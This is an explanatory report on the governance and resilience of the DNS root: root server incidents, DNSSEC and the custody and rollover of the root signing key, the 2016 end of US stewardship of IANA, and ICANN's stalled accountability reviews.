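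Ordinary users had no reason to notice, since very little in the root zone changes in three days. But the engineers responsible for .gov and .int were about to change those domains' cryptographic keys. The root zone holds a fingerprint of each domain's key, and a resolver that got an old fingerprint from C might have rejected genuine answers. Internet Society's *A root-server at the Internet's core lost touch with its peers* (2024) reports that the engineers postponed the changes. People disagreed about whether this made the incident serious. RSSAC's experts were then drafting rules for reporting incidents with a "material adverse effect" on the root service. One participant in RSSAC Caucus' *Security Incident Reporting and c-root incident* argued that the C incident would qualify if the service includes making changes to the zone possible, even though no lookup had failed.

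The L server had a different fault in January 2026. For more than four days, about 2,000 RIPE Atlas devices could not reach it over IPv4, the older form of internet addressing. Moura compared ten minutes before the fault with ten minutes during it and found 1,773 devices in 97 countries that timed out only during the fault. Of 356 devices on Deutsche Telekom's network, 353 failed to reach L. The same devices could still reach L over IPv6, and the other root servers were unaffected. L's sites were running normally, but packets were lost where a few large networks connect to one another. ICANN's engineers confirmed that an upstream provider was at fault, so they could not fix the problem themselves.

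The hijack of 20 June 2025 may have been deliberate. At 19:40 UTC, TNS-Plus, a network in Kazakhstan, began announcing that it could deliver traffic for root server addresses, and Uzbektelekom accepted the announcements. For ninety minutes, some systems in the region sent their queries to unauthorised servers. The root server operators' *June 2025 Route Hijack of Root Server Address Prefixes* (2025) reports that eight identities were affected. The operators believed it was the first documented hijack of root server routes by this method.

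A Verisign tool issued an alert after two minutes. The operators contacted both companies but had received no explanation by the time they published their report. They did not report what answers the unauthorised servers gave. Only resolvers that check signatures would have rejected false data. The false routes spread no further because of other networks' policies and the way routers choose between routes. Three of the eight address blocks already had RPKI statements, but Uzbektelekom was apparently not checking them. By July 2026, five of the blocks had RPKI statements.

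The operators had just as little authority over a surge in traffic a year later. On 29 June 2026 traffic to every root server doubled, from 1.6 million to 3.2 million queries per second. The operators traced the surge to a group of related networks and wrote to them several times. A representative replied on 3 July that an update to their resolver software had accidentally caused the surge. Traffic returned to normal on 7 July, after another request. The root server operators' *June 2026 Traffic Increase* (2026) found no measurable effect on the service.

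In each case, the repair depended on whoever ran the faulty equipment. ICANN could not order Cogent to update C, and no operator could order a network in Kazakhstan to withdraw a route. Instead, they had monitoring, contacts and the ability to embarrass people in public.

### Does diversity explain the reliability?

Liman said that the system as a whole has had 100% uptime since 2001, and the operators credit much of this to diversity. Caching, spare capacity, and a task that leaves the operators almost nothing to decide could also explain the record.

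Caching best explains why users did not notice the floods, which lasted minutes or hours, while resolvers can keep answers from the root for up to two days. Osborn estimated that only about 0.02% of lookups need a root server. That figure is uncertain, since Renard's estimate was a hundred times smaller. Pal objected that little about resilience can be inferred from it, and he was right, because every cache still has to be refreshed. Caching delays an attack's effect on users, and no attack has yet lasted longer than that delay.

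Caching can't explain why the service did not suffer in June 2026, when traffic stayed high for about eight days, long enough for every cached answer to expire several times over. Spare capacity is the obvious explanation. Osborn thought that a single machine costing about $10,000 could handle the whole world's root queries, and that 1,800 of the 1,900 machines could disappear without users noticing. But his estimate is for ordinary traffic. A terabit flood would overwhelm one such machine, so the large number of sites is still needed to withstand attacks.

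The lack of discretion also explains how twelve organisations stay consistent without a common contract. They all copy the same signed file, which leaves them nothing to interpret. They behave quite differently where they do have a choice. For example, they have adopted RPKI unevenly, and B took a long time to start using anycast. I would not expect them to stay so closely aligned if the job required them to make judgements.

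Diversity among the operators best explains why the faults at C and L had limited effects. If Cogent had run all thirteen servers, the whole root would have stayed at its 18 May version, and Bortzmeyer would have had no up-to-date root server to compare with C. Even then, users might not have noticed for some time, because according to Osborn, days can pass without any change that matters to them. When L became unreachable for part of the internet, resolvers there could still reach the twelve other servers by other routes.

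But one company could, at some expense, run thirteen servers with different software, hardware and network providers, and that would have contained the fault at L. Separate organisations also protect against a bad management decision, a bankruptcy or a court order affecting any one of them. Of the incidents described here, only the one at Cogent comes close to that kind of failure.

The operators' diversity also has gaps that no incident has yet exposed. The operators do not publish how much of the service depends on each of the four name-server programs, so outsiders can't tell how much of it a serious bug in one program would stop. Some servers also share buildings or connections. The Internet Society's *Measuring DNS Root Servers Under Change* reports that about 70% of measurement points saw at least two root servers in a shared location, although the overlap was mostly low. The case for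 twelve separate organisations therefore rests more on a single mistake at Cogent and on dangers, such as capture, that diversity may have helped prevent than on the attacks the operators have survived.

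## The shared custody of the root signing key

Signatures protect users from a dishonest operator, but they have also moved the power to falsify the root from the twelve publishers to whoever controls the signing keys, so custody of those keys matters a great deal.

### What a resolver checks

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer gives to everyone. Software combines the private key with a piece of data to produce the signature, which does not hide the data. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the data, and the check fails if even one character of the data has changed.

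DNSSEC adds such signatures to the DNS. Without them, a resolver can't reliably distinguish a genuine answer from a forged one. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky showed how easily an attacker could insert forged answers into a resolver's cache, and ICANN and Verisign began signing the root two years later.

The root has two pairs of keys. Verisign signs the contents of the root zone with the zone signing key each time the file changes. The key signing key, or KSK, signs only the root's list of its own keys, which authenticates Verisign's key. The KSK can therefore stay in a safe for months while Verisign signs every day. Verisign can also replace its own key each quarter without anyone reconfiguring a resolver.

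A resolver that checks signatures looks up www.example.com like this:

1. It already has the public half of the KSK, which engineers call the trust anchor. It uses this to check the root's list of keys, which includes Verisign's.
2. It uses Verisign's public key to check the fingerprint of .com's key in the root zone.
3. It fetches .com's keys, makes sure that one of them matches the fingerprint, and uses them to check the fingerprint of example.com's key.
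4. It repeats this for example.com and finally checks the address itself.

If any check fails, the user gets an error instead of an address. Many domains have no keys. For those, the level above supplies signed proof that there are none, and the resolver accepts the address without checking it.

### Doing without the operators

A signature is equally valid wherever the data came from, so users can verify a copy of the root zone from a stranger just as they can verify one from NASA. They still depend on the operators to answer queries and keep their copies current. In May 2024, users could not tell from the signatures that the data on Cogent's C server was three days old.

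The protection also has a gap, because a referral to .com includes a signature for the fingerprint of .com's key but not for the names and addresses of .com's servers. A dishonest operator could send a resolver to a false .com server, which could then give false addresses for domains without keys. Since December 2023, the root zone has included a signed checksum of its contents, which closes this gap for anyone who downloads the whole zone.

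The root zone file is only about two megabytes, so downloading it is practical. RFC 8806, an IETF memo from 2020, describes how a resolver can keep a complete copy locally and use it instead of querying the root servers. The resolver fetches updates from a server that offers the whole file, such as one of ICANN's, and must stop using its copy if it cannot refresh it in time. The resolver's users get faster answers for names it has not cached, and no root server operator sees their queries.

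A provider that distrusts all twelve root server operators can replace them with a local copy of the root zone without asking anyone. It still depends on ICANN and Verisign as much as before, because the copy is only useful while their signatures on it are valid.

### A key ceremony

The private half of the KSK exists only in encrypted backups and inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that can sign data without revealing the key. ICANN keeps a full set of equipment at each of two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. About four times a year, staff and outside keyholders meet at one of the sites to use the key. These ceremonies usually take three to four hours, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*.

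Fourteen of the outsiders are cryptographic officers, seven for each site. Each holds the key to a safe deposit box inside the building. Another seven are recovery key shareholders, who keep smart cards at home in case of a catastrophe. IANA chooses all of them from volunteers in the DNS technical community and excludes anyone directly affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists officers from thirteen countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile, Sri Lanka and Iceland. Only one of the fourteen is American. Four of the current 21 representatives have held their roles since 2010.

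At a routine ceremony, ICANN staff open two safes, one containing the modules and a laptop and the other containing the deposit boxes. Each officer unlocks a box and takes out a smart card (or an equivalent token for newer modules) in a sealed, numbered bag. An ICANN employee runs the ceremony from a published script, starting the laptop without a network connection, attaching it to a module, and inserting the officers' cards one at a time. The module becomes active after the third card. Under this system, called threshold control, an action needs a set number of keyholders out of a larger group.

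Verisign has already sent ICANN a request to sign the public zone signing keys for a coming quarter. Its representative reads out a fingerprint of the request, and the others compare it with the one on the screen so that nobody can substitute another key. The module then signs the key lists for the whole quarter, using signatures valid for overlapping periods of at most 21 days. Staff copy the signatures for Verisign, switch off the module and put everything into new sealed bags. ICANN streams the ceremony live and publishes the recording and the logs.

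The recovery shareholders seldom attend key ceremonies. ICANN's safes hold encrypted backups of the KSK, and any five of the seven shares can rebuild the key that decrypts them. Each shareholder must prove once a year that they still have their share.

### What the keyholders cannot do

The outside keyholders cannot sign anything without ICANN's staff. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the modules, the backups and everything needed to activate them to stay at the two sites. The officers take away only the keys to their boxes. The PIN gives them no extra control, because the policy sets it to 11223344 for every smart card. If all seven recovery shareholders met elsewhere, they could rebuild a decryption key but would not have the encrypted backups.

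They do not make the rules. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Termination Plan* (2025) leaves all critical decisions about ICANN's DNSSEC operations to an internal policy committee.

The keyholders also don't approve what goes into the root zone. A ceremony only authenticates Verisign's keys, which Verisign then uses to sign whatever changes ICANN authorises. If a court forced ICANN and Verisign to delete a country's domain, the new root zone file would carry a valid signature without any keyholder's approval.

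The officers can refuse to take part, but stopping the signing would take ten of the fourteen, because five of the seven would have to stay away at each of the two sites. If they succeeded, the existing signatures would run out around the end of the quarter, and every resolver that checks signatures would start rejecting the root. The officers could therefore threaten to break the system for millions of people but could not block one bad decision. Even that threat might fail, because the policy requires emergency procedures for ceremonies that too few officers can attend.

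The officers serve mainly as witnesses, since outside custody makes secret misuse of the key much harder than open misuse. The policy rules out "undetected theft, tampering, or unauthorized use" of the key, and the important word is "undetected". ICANN's staff could drill open the deposit boxes and use the cards, but the officers would find the damage at the next ceremony if alarms and auditors had not already exposed it.

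When the US government consulted on signing the root in 2008, it considered a stronger arrangement possible. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a diagram from that time, divides the KSK among several "root key operators". Each would hold a fragment, and all or some of them would have to cooperate to sign. Those organisations would have shared control of the signing itself, whereas today's keyholders help ICANN operate equipment that ICANN controls.

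### The jammed safe and the pandemic

Two failures in 2020 tested these procedures. In February, staff at El Segundo could not open one of the safes, and the ceremony planned for the 12th had to wait until a locksmith drilled through the lock. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* dates the ceremony to Sunday 16 February. The delay did no harm because Verisign did not need the new signatures until 1 April.

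The pandemic was a harder test, since the officers could not travel. For the ceremony on 23 April 2020, officers sent their deposit box keys to ICANN's staff, who opened the boxes while the officers watched by video. The staff also signed nine months' worth of key lists instead of the usual three, so that the next ceremony could wait until February 2021. That ceremony covered another nine months. Ordinary ceremonies, with the officers in the room, resumed in 2022.

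The normal rules did not allow this much signing in advance, because no signature may expire more than 180 days in the future. IANA changed the policy on 7 April 2020, sixteen days before the ceremony. In an emergency, ICANN may now create signatures that expire after that limit, provided it withholds them from Verisign until their expiry dates are within 180 days. Both organisations must consent and their executives must approve, but the policy does not require the keyholders' consent.

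The response was sensible, and the officers cooperated with it. But it also showed that ICANN can keep the root signed for at least a year and a half with no outside keyholder in the room. The safeguard the public sees in the recordings is partly a custom that lasts as long as ICANN wants to keep it.

### Replacing the key

ICANN also has to replace the KSK from time to time, both in case someone has stolen or broken it and to make sure the replacement process still works. This process, called a rollover, is difficult because every resolver that checks signatures needs the new trust anchor, and nobody can order resolver operators to install it.

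Most resolvers learn the new key automatically. ICANN publishes it in the root zone alongside the old key and uses the old key to sign the list containing both. A resolver that sees the new key there for 30 days starts to trust it. Someone has to update resolvers that cannot save the new key or that run old software with a fixed list of keys.

ICANN planned the first rollover for 11 October 2017. A few months earlier, some resolvers had begun to report which trust anchors they held, but the reports were confusing. According to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026), some resolvers listed keys that the root had never used, while others seemed to have the new key one day and only the old one the next. Several resolvers sharing one address could produce the second pattern. ICANN postponed the rollover for a year and used the time to contact software developers and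 resolver operators who had missed the new key.

The change went ahead on 11 October 2018. ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018) reports that resolver operators were well prepared. Some of them may have prepared because of the delay, so their readiness does not prove the delay was unnecessary.

APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) gives the KSK's intended working life as five years, but the first two keys each lasted about eight. ICANN had hoped to change the key every three years. The pandemic prevented a rollover in 2021. In 2023 ICANN generated a new key but abandoned it, because the maker of its hardware modules was ending support for them and the key would have been needed for longer than the modules were supported. ICANN moved to another maker's modules and generated the current key, KSK-2024, in April 2024.

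KSK-2024 appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025. By July 2026 more than 95% of the resolvers that send reports had it, according to Wessels and Arends. About 3.5% also still listed the key from 2010, which ICANN had revoked seven years earlier. These figures cover resolvers rather than users, and only those resolvers that send reports, so ICANN could not tell from them how many people would lose service.

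The rollover took place on schedule on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the rollover was complete and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) from JPRS, the Japanese registry. *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, from the German newsletter Domain Brief, found no major disruption in the first days. It did report an administrator whose mail was stuck because servers with older versions of Ubuntu could no longer look up signed domains, and an owner of an ASUS router whose firmware contained only the old key.

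The old key is still a valid trust anchor. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* schedules its revocation for 11 January 2027 and its removal from the root zone for 22 March. ICANN plans to generate the next key on 30 April, with a different signature algorithm. It intends to publish future keys about two years before they are due, so that it can switch early if someone steals the current one. After the January revocation, however, it will have no such spare until the next key has been in the root zone for 30 days.

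### How much protection three of seven gives

Threshold control protects a key only as far as the keyholders can fail separately. A simple calculation with invented figures makes this clear. Suppose that each of seven keyholders has a 5% chance of being compromised, by theft, bribery or threats, and that what happens to one has no bearing on the others. An attacker needs three of them. The chance that at least three are compromised is one minus the chance of none, one or two:

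1 − (0.95⁷ + 7 × 0.05 × 0.95⁶ + 21 × 0.05² × 0.95⁵) ≈ 0.0038

That is about 0.38%, far below the 5% risk of relying on one person. Adding a 1% chance that a single authority can compel all seven raises the total to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0038, or about 1.4%. This shared cause accounts for nearly three quarters of the total.

More keyholders would hardly help, as the same calculation for other arrangements shows.

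| Keyholders needed | Separate compromises only | With a 1% chance of compelling all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 0.38% | 1.37% |
| 3 of 14 | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 1.0% |
| 6 of 14 | 0.003% | 1.0% |

Doubling the group without raising the threshold makes an attack easier, because the attacker has more people to choose from. Doubling both removes nearly all the separate risk but leaves the 1% chance of common compulsion. Halving that chance while keeping the original three-of-seven arrangement would reduce the total risk to about 0.9%, lower than any other arrangement in the table. For any shared key, including a master key for AI chips, having keyholders under different jurisdictions therefore matters more than having many of them.

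By this measure, IANA chose the officers well. No two officers at the same site are listed under the same country, so no single government could easily compel three of them at home. But a government doesn't need the officers if it can reach the equipment, and both sites are in the United States. ICANN and Verisign also have their headquarters there, and the officers are in the country whenever they attend a ceremony.

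One of the officers, George Michaelson, an Australian who serves at Culpeper, has asked ICANN to reconsider this. In *A response to "Second IANA Naming Function Review Team (IFR2) Initial Report"* (2025), he praised the staff but wanted a formal review of whether to keep a module abroad, and suggested Geneva or Singapore, where ICANN already has offices. He also worried that American visa rules could keep officers away, and that routine use of the pandemic's workarounds would then reduce public trust in the process. ICANN's contract with PTI is also an obstacle, because it requires PTI to do this work in the United States. The review team decided that the matter was outside its remit and would go to the relevant authorities, according to ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2025).

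A site in Geneva would let ICANN go on signing if the United States closed its sites or kept the officers out. But each site has the whole key, so a government that wanted to misuse it would still need only one site, and the Swiss government would now have one within reach. Protecting against that would require splitting the key between countries, as the 2008 diagram proposed, but then a single uncooperative government might be able to stop the signing.

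## The end of United States stewardship, 2014 to 2016

Until October 2016, Verisign needed authorisation from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, to change the root zone. No statute gave the government authority over the DNS, according to *The Future of Internet Governance*, a September 2016 Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress. The government relied instead on the IANA functions contract with ICANN and a cooperative agreement with Verisign.

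### What the IANA contract allowed

NTIA (2014) described its routine in a set of slides. After checking a request, ICANN sent NTIA a signed email summarising the change. NTIA confirmed that the email had arrived securely and that it contained the standard information, a certification that ICANN had followed its procedures, and a request for authorisation. It then told Verisign to go ahead. For a new top-level domain or a change of manager, NTIA first checked that a report from ICANN was complete. In November 2014 NTIA received 47 requests to change the root zone, 30 to change the database of contacts, and 22 for new or transferred domains. It answered all of them within a day.

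NTIA called this role clerical and "judgment free". The Congressional Research Service notes that NTIA could have refused a change but never did. The role was also a weak check on ICANN, because NTIA mostly relied on ICANN's assurance that it had followed the rules.

The contract mattered more for what the government might do in an emergency. The internet community saw it as a backstop in case ICANN went bankrupt, stopped doing its job or fell under the control of a single interest. NTIA could also give the work to someone else when the contract expired. In March 2012 it rejected every bid for the next contract, including ICANN's, because none met its requirements. ICANN won the contract that July with a better bid.

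NTIA could influence ICANN without refusing anything. In 2005, after ICANN had agreed to negotiate a contract for .xxx, a domain for pornography, NTIA's head wrote to ICANN asking for more time to consider objections. ICANN postponed its decision and later rejected the domain. Other governments had also objected, so the letter may not have been decisive, but only the United States government held ICANN's contract.

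### The announcement of March 2014

On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it intended to hand over its role, and asked ICANN to organise the writing of a plan. The plan needed broad support and had to meet four conditions:

- support the multistakeholder model, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments share decisions and no group is in sole charge;
- keep the DNS secure, stable and resilient;
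- meet the needs of the organisations that use IANA's services;
- keep the internet open.

NTIA also ruled out any plan that would replace it with a government or an intergovernmental organisation. Both houses of Congress had passed resolutions supporting the multistakeholder model.

The government had described its role as temporary since 1998. It moved to give it up in 2014 partly because the role had become a diplomatic liability. NTIA's *Q and A on IANA Stewardship Transition* (2016) acknowledged that the role had long irritated foreign governments, some of which wanted the United Nations or its telecommunications agency, the ITU, to take over. In 2013, Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance made the role harder to defend. That October, the main technical organisations called for ICANN and the IANA functions to become more international.

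The ITU's head welcomed the announcement. But Milton Mueller warned that ICANN, like any organisation, wanted more autonomy and that others would have to keep it in check, according to CircleID's *US Gov Announces Intent to Transition DNS Functions* (2014).

### Three proposals and one plan

IANA maintains the root zone, allocates blocks of internet addresses to the regional registries, and keeps the lists of technical parameters that IETF standards require. A coordination group of 30 people from 13 communities asked the users of each service for a proposal.

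The numbers and protocol communities finished their proposals in January 2015. The five regional address registries proposed a contract under which ICANN would keep doing the work to agreed service levels, with a committee from the regions reviewing its performance. The IETF proposed to keep its existing agreement with ICANN. Both communities were organised outside ICANN and already had working relationships with it, so they could do without NTIA fairly easily.

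The names community missed the January deadline and submitted its proposal on 25 June, according to Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability*. Its working group had 19 appointed members and 115 other participants. The community faced a harder problem because ICANN both made policy for names and did the clerical work, and NTIA was the only outside party to the contract. Some members wanted a new organisation to hold the contract. Others wanted ICANN to take over NTIA's role under stronger rules.

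They compromised by moving the clerical work into a separate company, PTI, which ICANN would control. ICANN would take over NTIA's role of awarding the contract, and PTI would do the work that ICANN had been doing.

This made ICANN's accountability much more important. A second working group, open to anyone, worked on it in parallel, and NTIA refused to complete the transition until both groups had finished. The coordination group's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal* treated the names proposal as complete only if the accountability reforms went through.

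The second group's hardest dispute was over how much power the community should have over ICANN's Board. In August 2015 the group proposed making the community ICANN's sole member, which under California law would have given it extensive rights, including the right to sue on the corporation's behalf. The Board objected that the change was too large and untested. The group settled for making the community the sole designator, whose only statutory power is to appoint and remove directors. The community's other powers would come from ICANN's bylaws.

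ICANN's Board sent the combined plan to NTIA on 10 March 2016, and NTIA approved it on 9 June. The only technical change to the daily work was removing the step in which NTIA authorised changes. In their *Root Zone Administrator Proposal*, ICANN and Verisign planned to run a second copy of the whole system without that step. They ran the two systems in parallel for 90 days and finished successfully in July.

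### Opposition in Congress and the states' lawsuit

Some Republicans in Congress opposed the transition from the start, arguing that it would give authoritarian governments a chance to censor the internet. Congress barred NTIA from spending money on giving up its role, which helped delay the handover past September 2015, when the contract was originally due to expire. In June 2015 the House of Representatives voted 378 to 25 for the DOTCOM Act, which would have given Congress time to review the plan, but the Senate never passed it. In 2016 Senator Ted Cruz led a last campaign to require Congress's explicit approval for the transition.

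NTIA answered that the plan gave governments no new control. Government officials still could not serve as voting members of ICANN's Board, and the Board could still reject governments' advice. Corporate governance experts hired by NTIA thought a takeover by governments or companies was extremely unlikely. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce and Human Rights Watch supported the plan.

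Others objected mainly to the timing. One group quoted in CircleID's *NTIA to Allow IANA Functions Contract to Expire October 1* (2016) accepted the transition in principle but thought the administration was rushing it and ignoring the law. NTIA had also declined to run a trial of the new arrangements first. It argued that the daily work would not change and that the community had already tested the plan on paper against scenarios such as insolvency. It hoped the community would never need its strongest powers, so there would have been little to observe in a trial.

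Critics also argued that the root zone was government property, which only Congress can give away. In an opinion reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Property Implications of Proposed Transition of U.S. Government Oversight*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, said the root zone file was unlikely to be government property. The government owned a contractual right to have the IANA work done, but it would dispose of that right only if it terminated the agreements early. NTIA had the authority to do so, but it planned to let the contract run out.

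In late September, Congress passed a stopgap budget without renewing the spending ban. On 28 September the attorneys general of Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas sued in federal court in Texas to stop the transition. They made the property argument and claimed that the transition threatened free speech. On 30 September the judge refused to stop it, and the contract expired that night.

### The safeguards for IANA's work

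PTI is a California non-profit with ICANN as its only member. ICANN chooses three of PTI's five directors, and the committee that nominates some of ICANN's own Board members proposes the other two. PTI therefore has little independence from ICANN. The separation keeps the work in an organisation with its own contract and budget, so that someone else could take it over.

The Customer Standing Committee monitors PTI's performance every month. Its voting members are two representatives of generic domain registries and two of country-code registries, and it can add one from another kind of registry. Other groups, including the root server operators' committee, may send a liaison. Under the bylaws that ICANN (2026) circulated with proposed amendments, the committee first reports problems to PTI. If PTI does not fix them, the committee can take them to the two bodies that represent generic and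 country-code names within ICANN. It cannot itself start the process of replacing PTI.

About every five years, a team carries out a wider review of whether PTI is meeting its contract and whether the contract still meets PTI's customers' needs. The generic and country-code bodies can also call a special review if PTI persistently fails. A special review can lead to another working group, which may recommend moving the work to a different organisation. Both ICANN's Board and the Empowered Community, described below, would have to approve the move.

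The other two communities can leave more easily, since each has its own agreement with ICANN.

| IANA work | Who gives ICANN the job | How the work could move |
|---|---|---|
| Root zone | ICANN itself, through its contract with PTI | A special review, a working group, and approval by ICANN's Board and the Empowered Community |
| Address blocks | The five regional registries | The registries decline to renew the contract or end it over a breach |
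| Protocol parameters | The IETF | The IETF gives six months' notice |

Customers of any shared service can threaten to leave if they are organised separately from the provider, but they need the provider's cooperation to do so if they belong to its own decision-making bodies.

### The Empowered Community and independent review

The Empowered Community exists to hold ICANN's Board to the bylaws. It has five members, all bodies within ICANN: the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), its counterpart for country-code domains, the Address Supporting Organization (ASO), the Governmental Advisory Committee, and the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), which represents internet users. The root server operators' committee is not a member.

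The Community appoints the ICANN directors that the nominating bodies choose, and can remove one director or the whole Board. It can reject budgets, strategic plans and ordinary bylaw changes. Any large sale of ICANN's assets needs its approval, as does any change to the fundamental bylaws, which contain the main safeguards. The Community approves such a bylaw change only if at least three of its members support it and no more than one objects. It can go to court in California to enforce its powers.

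Rejecting a decision takes more effort. Anyone can ask a member of the Community to petition against it. The member has 21 days from the Board's notice to submit the petition, and at least one other member must then support it within about a week. The whole Community holds a forum and decides only if the petition gets this support. Governments cannot take part in a decision about how the Board has responded to their advice.

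The Independent Review Process lets a panel of arbitrators decide whether ICANN has broken its articles or bylaws. Anyone harmed by the alleged breach can bring a case, as can the Empowered Community. The process predates the transition, but the 2016 bylaws made the panel's decisions binding and extended the process to cover the actions of ICANN's staff as well as its Board. The process still excludes disputes over who should run a country-code domain.

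ICANN also added to its bylaws several periodic reviews that it had promised the government in a 2009 agreement. topDNS's *ICANN's Accountability and Transparency* explains that the community wanted to keep the reviews because ICANN would probably cancel the agreement after the transition. The agreement ended in January 2017.

### What the US government kept

The government's cooperative agreement with Verisign continued, but without the part about the root zone. SSAC, ICANN's security advisory committee, had asked NTIA to clarify what legal framework would replace that part. It was replaced by a contract between ICANN and Verisign, which now governs the compiling and signing of the root zone.

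The agreement's remaining provisions mainly concern .com. They limit the wholesale price Verisign may charge for a .com name and require government approval for some changes to the company's contract with ICANN. In 2018 the Commerce Department agreed to let Verisign raise the price by up to 7% in each of four years out of every six. Verisign raised it from $7.85 in 2021 to $10.26 in September 2024, and the agreement renewed that November for another six years.

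The agreement no longer lets the government order or block changes to the root zone. But the company that signs the root still needs the government's approval for important terms of its largest business, which the government could use to apply pressure, and ICANN's contract cannot prevent that.

The government also kept .gov and .mil, which nobody may change without its written consent. It has a seat on the Governmental Advisory Committee, and its agencies still run three root servers, since the transition changed little for the operators. ICANN and PTI remained subject to American competition law and to the laws of California, and California's authority over ICANN soon mattered more than any of the new safeguards.

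### The proposed sale of .org

In November 2019 the Internet Society announced that it would sell Public Interest Registry, the non-profit that runs .org, to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. The price was $1.135 billion. Around ten million domain names ended in .org, and many belonged to charities. Five months earlier ICANN had removed the limit on .org prices, after receiving more than three thousand comments, nearly all opposed.

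Charities feared higher prices and censorship. They also noticed that Fadi Chehadé, ICANN's chief executive until March 2016, was advising Ethos. The Internet Society replied that the money would fund its work permanently, and Ethos offered to limit price rises and set up a council to protect free expression.

The Empowered Community had no vote because its power to approve asset sales covers only ICANN's own assets, not the sale of a registry under contract with ICANN. That contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control, so the Board had to decide.

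California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, could intervene because his office supervises the state's non-profit corporations. He asked ICANN for documents in January 2020. On 15 April he urged it to reject the sale, writing that Ethos had revealed too little about its plans and that his office would take whatever action was necessary. On 30 April the Board refused consent. It objected to replacing a non-profit with a company that had to serve its investors, and to the $360 million of debt the deal would place on the registry.

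The Board might have rejected the sale even without Becerra's letter, since it had already asked difficult questions and postponed its decision several times, and public opposition was strong. But it discussed the letter when it explained its decision, and no one else involved had the same power to investigate ICANN or sue it on the public's behalf. The Internet Society complained that ICANN had acted as a regulator, which it was never meant to be.

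The outcome is mixed evidence about capture. The Board refused a deal that former insiders had helped to arrange, which counts against the idea that the domain industry controls it. However, the strongest outside pressure came from an official whom only Californians elect, so a global organization no longer under federal supervision still depended on a state supervisor.

### The reviews since 2018

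The safeguards for IANA's daily work have a good record. Lindqvist (2025), in *CEO Report to the Board*, reported that PTI met 99.7% of its service targets for names in 2025 and that customer satisfaction was 96.9%. The first full review began in September 2018. In September 2025, ICANN's Board accepted all four recommendations from the second review. ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)* records that planners then gave them the highest priority, and work on them has begun.

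The reviews of ICANN itself have gone much worse. Its bylaws require a community team to examine its accountability and transparency every five years. The third such team reported in May 2020, and the fourth should have started in 2023. The Board postponed it in 2024 and again in May 2025. Two other reviews, on security and on domain registration data, are on hold until it happens. ICANN's *Standard Bylaws Amendment* acknowledges that the organisation is not complying with its bylaws.

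A plausible reason for the delay is that reviews overlapped, volunteers were tired, and new reviews began before ICANN had carried out the recommendations of the old ones. The Board therefore asked a community group to redesign the review system, which *ICANN's mighty overlord flexes on transparency* (Murphy, 2025) describes as a review of the reviews.

Volunteers still found time for other work. Lindqvist reported that the group helping to prepare the rules for the next round of new top-level domains had held 197 meetings. Those meetings may help explain why people were tired, but they also show that ICANN's community gave the new domains priority.

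ALAC tried to force the accountability review to start. On 19 June 2025 it asked the other members of the Empowered Community to join a formal request for the Board to reconsider. According to Murphy, no member had attempted this since the transition. The Empowered Community Administration's *Community Reconsideration Termination Notice* (2025) records that no other member had supported the request by the 11 July deadline. In the GNSO Council's mailing-list thread *Petition for an EC Request Reconsideration* (2025), one councillor thought a "workflow issue" was a poor reason to use the Community's powers for the first time.

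In May 2026 the Board approved a bylaw amendment that pauses the reviews for 12 months, or 24 at most. ALAC petitioned against it. ALAC calculated in its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) that the next accountability report might not appear until September 2029, more than nine years after the last. It also objected to changing the rule after ICANN had broken it. Its chair suggested to the other members that remaining in breach might be better than "sidestepping the bylaws in this way" (ALAC, 2026).

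Again no other member joined, and the petition lapsed on 9 June. The Number Resource Organization's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026) reports that the address registries asked their communities for views and received none in favour. The GNSO's council also declined, and Chew (2026) forwarded the reasons of its intellectual property group in *GNSO Council has not supported the ALAC Rejection Action Petition*. Most of the group's members who gave a view shared ALAC's concerns but preferred a time-limited pause to an open-ended breach. They also feared that rejecting the amendment would delay the reviews further, but conceded that the accountability measures "have not yielded the results that we envisioned".

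At the same time, the Empowered Community was considering two changes to the fundamental bylaws, both about IANA oversight. One extends the interval between reviews of the Customer Standing Committee from three years to five. The other counts the five years between IANA reviews from the previous team's final report instead of its first meeting. If a review takes two years, the next can now begin seven years after that review started. The Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026) lists four members in favour, including ALAC but not governments.

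These changes are modest, and there are good reasons to leave time to carry out recommendations. But in the summer of 2026 the Community approved longer intervals for two kinds of review and let the Board pause others. The redesign may loosen the schedule permanently. A draft in ICANN's *Review of Reviews Cross Community Group* (2026) proposed holding accountability reviews every five years and structural reviews every fifteen, and letting ICANN defer both.

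### Independence and its critics

Mueller tells the history of the transition in his book *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace*. The Internet Governance Project's *New Book Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025) summarises his account. ICANN was meant to be a new kind of global institution outside the control of governments, but continuing American control compromised that idea and provoked conflicts over sovereignty. The US government held on partly because of ICANN's early instability and weak accountability. In Mueller's view, the transition ended that control and made ICANN more accountable through systematic reform.

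His first claim is well supported. PTI has worked reliably since NTIA's authorisation ended. His second claim looks weaker. On 19 May 2025, six days after the book came out, the Board postponed the accountability review for the second time.

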